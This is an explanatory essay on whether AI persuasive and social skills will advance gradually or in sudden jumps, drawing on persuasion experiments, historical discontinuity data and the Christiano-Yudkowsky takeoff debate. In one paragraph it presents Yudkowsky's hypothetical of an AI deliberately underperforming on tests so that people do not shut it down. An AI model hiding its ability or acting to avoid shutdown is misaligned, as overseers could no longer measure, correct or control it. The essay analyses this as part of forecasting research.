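# Will AI's social and persuasive skills improve gradually or in jumps?

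## What the skills are, how they are measured and what counts as a jump

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from enormous collections of text and write replies to whatever a person types. Much of what people do with them is social. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers with help from more than 100 independent experts, says that AI "companion" apps have tens of millions of users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that political campaigns reportedly use chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. In the paper's own experiments, AI was more persuasive in text than elite debaters.

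These abilities have already improved a lot. People disagree about whether they will keep improving in steps small enough to see coming, leap ahead with a single advance, or slow down towards a ceiling. The answer determines how much warning anyone gets. This year's measurements are a fair guide to next year's systems if persuasion improves a little with each release, but not if it can leap.

### Three skills that can come apart

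Psychologists have long used the phrase "social intelligence" for several abilities. *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models built from arguments on Reddit, cites Edward Thorndike's 1920 definition, which combined understanding people with managing them. Daniel Goleman later separated the two into awareness of what others feel and think and the ability to use that awareness. *ZenGen* (2026), which sorts social tasks for language models into 71 types, makes much the same distinction and adds judgement about social norms.

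For the question of pace it helps to separate three skills.

- Understanding people covers theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and also the reading of emotion.
- Handling an interaction covers rapport, negotiation and emotional support. Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is an early example: it came first in an online tournament against 21 people by predicting what the other players intended and writing messages to suit.
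- Changing minds or behaviour is persuasion. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count it as AI persuasion whenever an AI system changes what its users believe, whether or not anyone intended the change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never meant it to do.

The third skill may not depend on the first, so a machine that argues well may still read people poorly. The best evidence for this comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a weakness in the classic false-belief test. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. The correct answer, "in the basket", seems to show an understanding of Sally's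 false belief, but the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the same answer without any thought about beliefs.

Their replacement is a game in which a persuader has to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things (in one version, the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them), which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. Revealing two particular facts will persuade the target, but revealing everything will lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore needs to find out what the target knows and values, then choose what to disclose.

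In the first experiment, the target was a bot with fixed preferences that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and was unaffected by rhetoric. When the game displayed the bot's knowledge and preferences on screen, o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When the game hid them, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than the 10% benchmark for random disclosure, and humans 29%. o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 a game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts.

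The researchers then used human targets. With the information still hidden, o3 succeeded in 51% of games when the targets played assigned values, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When the targets followed their own values, the rates were 43% and 37%. Neither gap is statistically significant, and some of the groups were very small (23 games for o3 in the last comparison), so the safe reading is that o3 matched people here. Both of o3's rates are still far above the earlier 6%. Human targets volunteer what they care about, and they seem to tolerate large amounts of information, which the bot penalized.

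Moore and colleagues concede that o3's failure against the bot might reflect poor multi-step planning or trouble working with such an unhelpful partner, rather than an inability to understand minds. o3 is also old by late-2026 standards, and a current model may well do better. But neither point shows that a model must understand minds to be persuasive.

Zamani and colleagues found a milder split on their Reddit material. In one task, models had to forecast what a person would believe, feel and intend after reading a reply. In another, they had to pick which of two replies had changed the person's mind. The best human outperformed the models at forecasting, but the strongest model slightly outperformed the best human at picking the reply. The human participants were three computer science students, and recognising a persuasive reply is easier than writing one.

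### How a persuasion experiment works

Persuasion is the easiest of the three skills to measure, and most measurements come from one experimental design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it with 76,977 British adults. Participants first rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to talk with a language model instructed to argue for a set position, as most did, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations with the model lasted nine minutes on average. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

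The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people who met the persuader and the control group. If average agreement ends at 61 in the first group and 53 in the second, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). A small shift by everybody or a large shift by a few can produce the same average, so an effect of 8 pp does not mean that 8% of people switched sides. Studies need a control group because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice, even without a persuader. They assign people to groups at random because those who choose to argue with a chatbot may differ from those who don't, perhaps by being easier to persuade.

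Differences in design matter when comparing studies. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with a model about a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of merely chatting. They also randomly matched participants in real time with either an AI or a human persuader, so that both faced the same sort of audience. One experiment measured behaviour by recording how much real money people gave to Save the Children. This addresses a worry that Burtell and Woodside take from the psychologist Carl Hovland, that people may change their answers to a question without changing how they act.

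Hovland also worried that the change might not last. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. A headline figure measured minutes after the conversation therefore overstates the lasting effect.

The size of an effect also depends on the audience. In the conversations that the 2025 team expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 pp across all participants and 26.5 pp among those who had disagreed at the outset, whose views had more room to change. A later study that recruited only people who disagreed could report a much larger effect even if its model were no more persuasive. Two figures from different years therefore show progress only if the audience, issues and control group were similar, and the cleanest comparisons are between models within one experiment.

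### The stages of training

Several of the later arguments turn on where improvement comes from, and they need a few technical terms.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape its behaviour, such as training it on examples of good conversations or using reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want. The *International AI Safety Report* judges that recent gains in general capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from size alone.

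Researchers measure a model's scale by its effective compute, the amount of calculation that goes into pre-training. For the open models in the 2025 persuasion study, this is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of text fragments the model learned from. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters and 2.4 trillion fragments, used about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The estimate for the largest, xAI's Grok-3, is about 60,000 times higher. Because the range is so wide, researchers plot scale in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and ask how many points of persuasion each one adds.

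A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent makes plans and interacts with its surroundings, for instance by creating files or acting on the web. A chatbot that argues with a volunteer for nine minutes is barely an agent, but one that chooses whom to contact, remembers them and contacts them again the next week would be.

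### What counts as a jump

"Sudden" is a slippery word, and the most careful attempt to pin it down comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI partly through the history of other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extending the earlier trend. The unit is years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which amounts to:

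size of discontinuity = (progress since the last measurement ÷ earlier progress per year) − years that actually passed

Ten years or more makes a moderate discontinuity and a hundred or more a large one.

In a hypothetical case, a system's persuasive effect has risen by 1 pp a year for some time and stands at 6 pp. A year later, a new release reaches 18 pp. That 12 pp gain would have taken twelve years at the old rate but took one, so it is a moderate discontinuity of eleven years.

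The size of a discontinuity depends on the earlier rate of progress. Had the effect been rising by 4 pp a year, the same 12 pp gain would be three years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of two years, and AI Impacts would not report it. At 1 pp a year, a large discontinuity would take a gain of more than 100 pp, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A prediction that AI persuasion will never see a large discontinuity may therefore reflect the limits of the scale.

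AI Impacts also considers whether a discontinuity is robust, meaning that a researcher judges the new point to depart clearly from a well-established trend. It requires at least two earlier data points to measure a discontinuity. That standard will often be hard to meet in persuasion research, because comparable measurements are few and recent. AI Impacts also excludes the first machine to do something at all, because its method would count that as infinitely many years of progress.

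Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose the effect doubles each year, from 1 pp to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The last step adds as much as all earlier progress combined, but anyone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted it, so the discontinuity relative to the exponential trend is zero. AI Impacts gives another example in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work). In a feedback loop where AI speeds up AI research, each step would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there is no discontinuity, though the group grants that a quick enough loop would feel much like one to the people living through it.

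People who agree on the data can disagree about whether it contains a jump, because the answer can depend on which curve they assume the trend follows. AI Impacts generally assumes that a trend is linear or exponential, and on that assumption the record tonnage of Royal Navy ships has eleven moderate discontinuities. It has none if the trend is assumed to be hyperbolic, a curve that eventually steepens faster than an exponential.

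### Skill, score and effect

They can also be measuring different things. The underlying skill, the test score and the effect in the world can each change smoothly or suddenly, and any one can change without the others. A test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. A small gain in skill can change the result of a close election. A developer who gives a hundred million new users access to an existing model changes its effect on the world in a week without changing its skill.

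Persuasive skill could also grow quickly while its effect on public opinion hardly changed. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. An obvious source of this gap in persuasion is that participants in the 2025 study were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how far people will put up with long, fact-heavy political conversations unpaid.

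People hold three views about how AI's social and persuasive skills will develop. The first is that they will keep improving along trends that people can measure and extend, as most technologies have. The second is that a single advance, such as a new training method or the addition of a missing ability, will carry AI far above those trends in one step. The third is that social skill will lag behind AI's other abilities or level off, because people are hard to read and persuade and have limited attention.

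## The case for gradual improvement

People who expect AI's social skills to improve gradually point out that other technologies have mostly advanced in small steps, and they think competition explains why. Both arguments come from debates about technology and AI in general, so it isn't obvious how well they apply to persuasion or emotional support.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts investigated 21 cases of technological progress, including the cotton gin, the printing press and penicillin, and measured 38 trends within them. It found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which equaled at least a hundred years. Most of the 88 departed from trends too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

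Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020). The first nuclear weapons had roughly 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress at once.

Chess programs improved gradually. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped ahead of its trend by ten or more years of progress, even though machines overtook the human world champion during that time. The trend was so smooth that a program four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out.

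AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed discontinuous and offered a bounty for suggestions. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but because of how the cases were selected, that is only a loose upper bound on how common such discontinuities are in similar technologies. Even in this set, they accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selected sample. Its author read up on 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. The essay guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, and rounds this up to 10%. That guess looks reasonable, because AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three of the eight technologies that both projects covered, while the essay rated seven of them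 as plausible big discontinuities. Still, these are one person's quick judgements, and the author admits that an interest in discontinuities may have produced false positives.

For AI, the author raised the estimate to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity, with a 2% chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that has them. That works out to about a 5% chance over ten years. The author concedes that the adjustment was not principled, so the figure is only a rough starting point.

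These base rates are stronger evidence against very large jumps than against smaller ones, such as five years' worth of persuasive progress in one year, because these fall below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Grace also counted 15 trends out of 38 whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was only 19 years ahead of the trend when it set the airspeed record in 1956. But the record had been rising by 16 mph a year, and afterwards it rose by 129 mph a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI's persuasive skills would be a reason to expect further fast progress, and forecasts based on the old trend would keep being too low.

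### Why competition should smooth progress

The best-known argument for gradual progress in AI comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" set off a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes their exchange.

1. When a capability is valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches.
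2. They soon find the easy gains. A trivial change that makes a product ten times better will not lie unused for years while competitors are looking for exactly that.
3. The remaining gains take effort, and the effort produces intermediate versions. Anyone who can build something impressive this year could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and people would have wanted that one too.
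4. On the measure that everyone is trying to improve, each record should therefore be only a little better than the last.

Progress can be gradual even when it comes from a completely new method. The new method usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, and people have to work on it before it catches up. If they publish results along the way, outsiders can track how both methods perform and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

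Gradual improvement could still be fast. Christiano calls progress gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling now takes about 25 years, so even his gradual scenario would be chaotic to live through. His argument makes a jump less likely, but he still gives the fast scenario a chance of about one in three.

AI Impacts' data offer some support for the fourth step. The group sorted its trends by how closely each measure matched the technology's purpose. The sixteen trends that tracked a desirable feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six that came close to measuring the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, averaged 0.3 each, and none of their discontinuities was large.

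One would expect this if people work hardest on the main purpose and leave the side features to chance. But six trends is a very small sample, and some side features attract plenty of effort. For example, builders have often wanted the tallest building. Grace listed the effect of effort on smoothness as an open question.

### When nobody is trying

Christiano's argument applies only to what people are trying to improve, a limit he sets in reply to an objection from human evolution. The objection is that humans became vastly more capable within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees, so AI could do the same. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time. He writes that the same holds for human inventions,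 where "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time".

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight because the company has stopped neglecting something easy, not because it has become exceptionally good at selling.

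The Paris Gun may be a real example. Germany used it in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, and its shells climbed to 42 km, which AI Impacts counts as 227 years of progress in altitude. Grace suggests that such a gun had perhaps been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. Christiano similarly explains AlphaGo's leap ahead of earlier Go programs by saying that too few people had invested in the problem to fill in the intermediate steps.

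*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* accepts that a system can improve smoothly on the measure it is optimised for and jump on another, but says the likelihood of this in practice depends on how the two measures are related and on the method of optimisation. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is more doubtful about Christiano's side, and gives only 30% confidence to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. It offers three reasons for doubt.

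- Researchers overlook good ideas, sometimes for years. The field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's language models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*.
- Developers can only train for what they can give good feedback on. If a skill is hard to score, they may train on easier tasks and hope that the skill comes along, which leaves its progress partly to luck.
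- A good idea may be worth more when more computing power is available. An insight that everyone misses for ten years could then produce a bigger jump than it would have at the start.

### Which social skills do developers work on?

Companion apps sell warmth and emotional support, so a company whose companion is cold or tactless will probably lose users to a rival. If these companies do compete on warmth, Christiano's argument implies that AI's warmth will improve steadily.

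The prediction covers only what companies compete on, though. A company can easily see whether users come back, but it has a much harder time seeing whether they are less lonely after six months. AI's skill at keeping people talking could therefore improve smoothly while its effect on their wellbeing suddenly gets better or worse, because nobody is using that effect to guide development.

Developers have less commercial reason to improve persuasion, at least in general-purpose assistants. People pay for help with their work and answers to their questions, but hardly anyone pays to have their own political views changed. Other customers, such as political campaigns, might pay for persuasion. But outsiders can't easily tell how much effort developers have put into persuasion as a goal in its own right, so the case for gradual progress is weaker here.

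Persuasion is also hard to score. A program can check computer code by running it, but measuring a persuasive effect takes a control group and many people. Developers might therefore neglect persuasion even if they valued it. A cheap substitute for human feedback could remove this obstacle all at once, and the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained is an early example.

The size of the improvement from post-training for persuasion is evidence about whether developers had neglected persuasion, and so about whether Christiano's argument applies. A research team training directly for persuasion should have gained little if developers had already made the easy improvements, and a lot if nobody had tried.

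Arguing in text draws heavily on knowledge, clear writing and the ability to follow instructions. These abilities make an assistant more useful, so developers have reason to compete on them. If models persuade mostly by using these abilities, as o3 seemed to in Moore and colleagues' game, persuasion should improve at about the pace of general ability, even if no developer aims at it. Measurements of how persuasion changes with a model's scale test this prediction.

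The reply is incomplete, because o3 was poor at finding out what an unhelpful listener knew and wanted. If developers have neglected that part of the skill, training could improve it quickly.

Even then, the exception implies a burst of catching up more than a series of jumps. Once several developers are working on a skill, they use up the easy gains and the ordinary argument for gradual improvement applies again. The burst will be less surprising if small, public efforts come before large ones. Academic experiments on persuasion can give this warning, though a company that trained for persuasion in private could still surprise everyone else.

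### Whether everything looks smooth afterwards

One commenter on the essay about the 50 technologies objected that almost any change looks "continuous" in hindsight if people search enough archives and examine enough variables. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, but they still surprised people who had not been watching it. The commenter proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the groups that had to respond to it. European ships, for example, may have improved steadily but seemed to change suddenly to people in Tokugawa Japan.

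A similar dispute arose over GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One participant pointed out that successive GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that no one had been able to predict from a perplexity score which useful abilities would appear at that score. Yudkowsky called the gradualist use of such trends a "shell game", in which people point to a smooth line after the abilities that matter have jumped, then promise that those abilities will improve smoothly next time.

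Christiano replied that he was happy to make predictions about whatever his critics cared about, including the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its score on any current benchmark. He said they should propose another measure if they thought these were the wrong ones.

The historical studies also found jumps, which counts against the charge that they could make any progress look gradual. The 50-technology essay lists 12 big jumps, which its author pointed out in reply to the commenter. One of them was radar, which went through several steadily improving versions during the Second World War but advanced fast enough to count as a jump. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities.

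The critics have a point about the choice of curve, which matters as much for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, as for the Royal Navy's ships. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the naval trend if that trend is exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it is hyperbolic.

Hindsight is much less of a problem when people choose the measure and the curve beforehand, as they can for persuasion. The persuasive effect is closer to what people worry about than perplexity is, because it measures changes in opinion. A gradualist can predict how large the effect of next year's models will be in a comparable experiment, and the prediction could turn out wrong.

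Even if AI persuasion improves smoothly in such experiments, its effects outside them could change suddenly, as the speed of Atlantic crossings did. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone following the progress of aeroplanes could have seen this coming, but not someone following only the record for ocean crossings. Election results and fraud losses may be equally poor guides to progress in AI persuasion if it has to pass some threshold, such as a certain cost or reach, before it affects them.

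## The case for sudden jumps

Yudkowsky expects AI to improve fairly steadily until it suddenly leaps far ahead. He and Christiano argued about this on a chat server in September 2021, and *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* calls the leap a "phase change". They were discussing general intelligence, so anyone who expects a leap in persuasion or emotional skill has to show that the same reasoning applies. There are four main arguments that it does, and they don't all imply the same kind of jump.

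### From apes to humans

Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase brought nothing very dramatic, but the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that equal increases in size can bring very different returns. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his argument that developers might make their models a hundred times larger every few years, get a modest improvement most times, and then once get a system that can take over the world.

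The change was also quick. Animals have been evolving for roughly 500 million years, and humans and chimpanzees separated only about seven million years ago. Scaled to the history of AI research, seven million years is about one year, though the essay calls this comparison forced.

Brain size may not be the main reason humans can do so much more than chimpanzees. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) attributes most of the difference to better mental algorithms. It also considers the possibility that humans achieve more because they are far more numerous and can share what they learn. In that case, a single human brain may account for much less of the Moon landing than it appears to. If sharing knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, AI can't get the same gain by crossing it again.

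Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only just over that threshold. Humans can't copy a skill from one brain into another or run a thousand duplicates of Einstein, but AI systems could do the equivalent. He also asks why the printing press brought such large gains if speech and writing had already used up the benefits of communication.

Social learning could cause a jump. Suppose a skill passes from one person to the next, and each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability *p*. On average, 1/(1 − *p*) people will hold the skill before the chain breaks. That is 5 people if copying works 80% of the time, 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses the increase from 90% to 95%, taken from work by Lewis and Laland, and suggests that culture may have abruptly become more useful as our ancestors made fewer copying errors. A commenter objected that some skills are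 much easier to copy than others, so people would cross the threshold for catching fish long before the one for building houses, and the total number of skills they could pass on might grow smoothly. The essay's author agreed that this was a good point.

The same essay weakens the case for a jump in social skill by separating social skills, such as recognising faces and reading emotions, from cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. According to the essay, chimpanzees are already pretty good at the social skills but lack culture. AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution was selecting for the ability to prosper physically and socially, and that it is quite unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids. So the human example is better evidence for a leap in science and technology than for a leap in reading people. Persuasion does depend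 heavily on language, which chimpanzees don't have, but language models already have it.

Pope (2023) gives the most convincing reply to the whole argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small learning updates in a 20-year generation, at two a second. Before culture, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died, and only slight genetic changes carried over. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it can through evolution. Individual brains could therefore have improved smoothly all along, and the explosion could have come from culture removing a severe limit on how much learning passed between generations.

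AI developers don't have a bottleneck like that to remove. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they don't delete what it has learned after each small change to its design. Christiano's reply, that evolution wasn't trying to produce technology, depends on some trust that developers will look for improvements in the right places. Pope's reply doesn't need that trust, because he attributes the human jump to a cause that is absent from AI training.

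Social skill may have a small version of the bottleneck. A chatbot that finds a way to calm an angry customer in one conversation usually can't use it in the next, unless its developer trains it on the record of the first. Saving those lessons could bring a burst of improvement. But developers know the lessons are being lost, and the loss is far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

Of the four arguments, this one most clearly predicts a real discontinuity, in which one more increase in scale, no larger than the earlier ones, takes AI far above the trend. If equal increases in scale keep adding similar amounts of persuasive effect, the argument loses support, but only slowly, because Yudkowsky also expects smooth growth until the jump.

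### When steady gains flip the result

Even if skill grows smoothly, its effects could change suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but the increase from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Contests show the effect more exactly. In chess, a player whose rating is *d* points above an opponent's has an expected score of

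1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

which, if we ignore draws, is the chance of winning. Suppose that persuaders had ratings like these, and that an AI and a skilled human compete to win over the same undecided listener. The AI starts 400 points behind and gains 100 points a year while the human stays the same. The last column gives its chance of winning a majority of 101 such listeners, if each decides independently.

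| Year | AI's rating minus the human's | Chance of winning one listener | Chance of winning most of 101 listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | about 0% |
| 1 | −300 | 15% | about 0% |
| 2 | −200 | 24% | about 0% |
| 3 | −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | +100 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 6 | +200 | 76% | about 100% |

The AI's chance of winning over a single listener never rises by more than 14 percentage points in a year, which is fast but not a jump. When it has to win over a majority, however, it goes from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory in two years. On the straight-line trend of the first three years, the gain in year 4 alone would have taken about 700 years.

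So this argument predicts a sudden jump in outcomes without a jump in skill. An observer could have predicted the reversal from the AI's success rate with single listeners, but not from who won the majority. The reversal would be less abrupt among real listeners than in the table, because they share news, friends and loyalties and so don't decide independently.

AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often cause jumps in the things people value. It imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who knew this would spend up to nearly a hundred times the cost of an ordinary gun to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this argument, although nuclear weapons seem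 to fit it.

The reply has some force for political persuasion. A campaign that expects AI to decide the election will buy it early, and so will its opponent. The table shows the gap between an AI and an unaided human, but if both campaigns have similar systems, the gap between them stays near zero however good the systems become. The reply is much weaker for fraud. A pensioner doesn't know that AI callers have just become more convincing than any human swindler, and has bought no protection against them.

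AI Impacts also points out that "competing with humans" is not a single threshold, because people differ in skill and the comparison with machines varies by task. An AI might overtake an average volunteer, a professional canvasser and a champion debater in different years, and each step would change the world a little more. AI Impacts would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some important ability. A long gap between AI matching ordinary people and matching the best would therefore be evidence against a sudden crossing, while passing nearly everybody within one or two releases would be evidence for it.

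All this assumes that the underlying skill is visible, but Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI might hide it. In one illustration of his view, an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its IQ every six months and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. If it expects people to switch it off once they realise how close it is, its best plan is to appear less intelligent for a year. Observers would record slow progress and then a large jump, even though the AI's ability had grown smoothly. Concealing ability is itself a social skill, so tests of deception and persuasion would be among the easiest for such an AI to manipulate.

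### One system with every style

People who believe in superhuman persuasion often point to the most persuasive humans. A gifted salesman, a revolutionary politician and a cult leader each win over people whom the other two would not. Perhaps nearly everyone is susceptible to some persuader. If so, a system that had mastered every known style, and could tell which one to use, would outdo any individual human without inventing anything new.

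How much an AI would gain from mastering several persuasive styles depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose there are ten styles and each works on 20% of people. If the groups overlap only by chance, 89% of people are susceptible to at least one style (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the same 20% are susceptible to all ten, an AI that mastered every style would still reach only 20%.

Learning the styles one at a time would bring smooth progress with shrinking gains. In the favourable case, the first style reaches 20% of people, the second adds 16 percentage points and the tenth adds less than three. But a system that knew all ten would reach 89% of people only if it chose the right style for each listener. If it picked one at random each time, it would still succeed only 20% of the time.

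A sudden jump is therefore possible. Language models have already read sermons, sales manuals and political speeches, so they may know many styles of persuasion that they can't yet match to the right person. Matching them requires the kind of skill that o3 lacked in Moore and colleagues' game, where it was poor at drawing out what an unhelpful target knew and wanted. If a new training method taught models this skill in one step, what they already know about persuasion could become useful all at once.

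This resembles what AI Impacts calls the "uneven skills" argument. A self-driving car has to be safe in every respect before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers do with satellite navigation. Similarly, a salesman who is good at reading customers can ask a chatbot for the wording, so much of the combined benefit would arrive before any AI could manage the whole conversation. But AI Impacts concedes that people can't always take advantage of a computer's speed. A salesman with a chatbot can still hold only a few conversations an hour, so full automation might bring a jump in the number of people reached even without a jump in skill.

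The premise about famous persuaders is also weaker than it looks. A cult leader relies on isolation, group pressure and sometimes drugs as well as style. Followers also choose their leaders, so the people who fell for a famous preacher were probably the easiest for him to persuade. Nobody knows how many of the people he didn't win over would have fallen for someone else, and some people doubt that persuasion can improve this much.

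A system that could simulate a particular listener could also rehearse, trying many arguments on the simulation and using only the one that worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, which scored at least a dozen drafts of each reply, was a crude version of this.

Rehearsing drafts in a simulation also has diminishing returns. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve and the simulation predicts them perfectly, the best of 12 drafts will beat the average by about 1.6 standard deviations, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2. With an imperfect simulation, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the predicted and real effects. At a correlation of 0.3, the best of 1,000 drafts beats the average by only about one standard deviation, which is less than a perfect simulation gets from 12. More computing power for drafting would therefore bring slow gains. A sudden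 improvement in the simulation's accuracy could bring a jump, but only once, and only if the drafts differ much in their effects.

Experimenters can test the combination argument by comparing a system that picks a style for each listener with one that uses the single best style on everybody. If the two do equally well, either the styles persuade mostly the same people or the system can't tell which style works on which listener. If the tailored system does no better even when it knows a great deal about each listener, that is strong evidence against the argument.

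### When AI improves AI

Social skill could also jump as part of a general jump in AI capabilities. If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve their successors much faster than human researchers can, and persuasion and emotional skill could rise along with coding and mathematics.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates the mechanism with computer chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5 and so on. The total approaches 36 months, by which time the speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a trend produced by human researchers working at a constant speed is a poor guide to what happens when the researchers speed up. He doesn't offer it as a forecast, since physical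 limits would intervene.

Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expects it to speed up research slightly, then significantly, then radically, so growth will steepen without a break. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in the input makes an enormous difference to the output. If each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, a single neutron leads to a total of about 1,000 and the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, the reaction can keep growing.

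*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the comparison confusing, because intelligence doesn't decay as a neutron population does. It describes research as a mixture of human and machine labour in which the human share gradually shrinks. In some laboratories, interns already do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so a researcher can be capable of most of the work but not all of it. This view seems right, and it makes a smooth acceleration more likely than a sudden start. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate the world, and it would want quantitative models before treating this one as an exception.

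*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of smooth acceleration. He predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within another year. The spillover argument therefore mostly supports expecting fast but continuous progress, with a discontinuity only if Yudkowsky is right that AI self-improvement can go critical like a nuclear pile.

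It is less clear that social skill would improve as quickly. Pope accepts that AIs doing AI research could cause a fast takeoff, but he sees no reason to expect sudden gains across many abilities unless the training data expands to cover them. An AI with better learning algorithms would still need information about what comforts a grieving person or changes a voter's mind.

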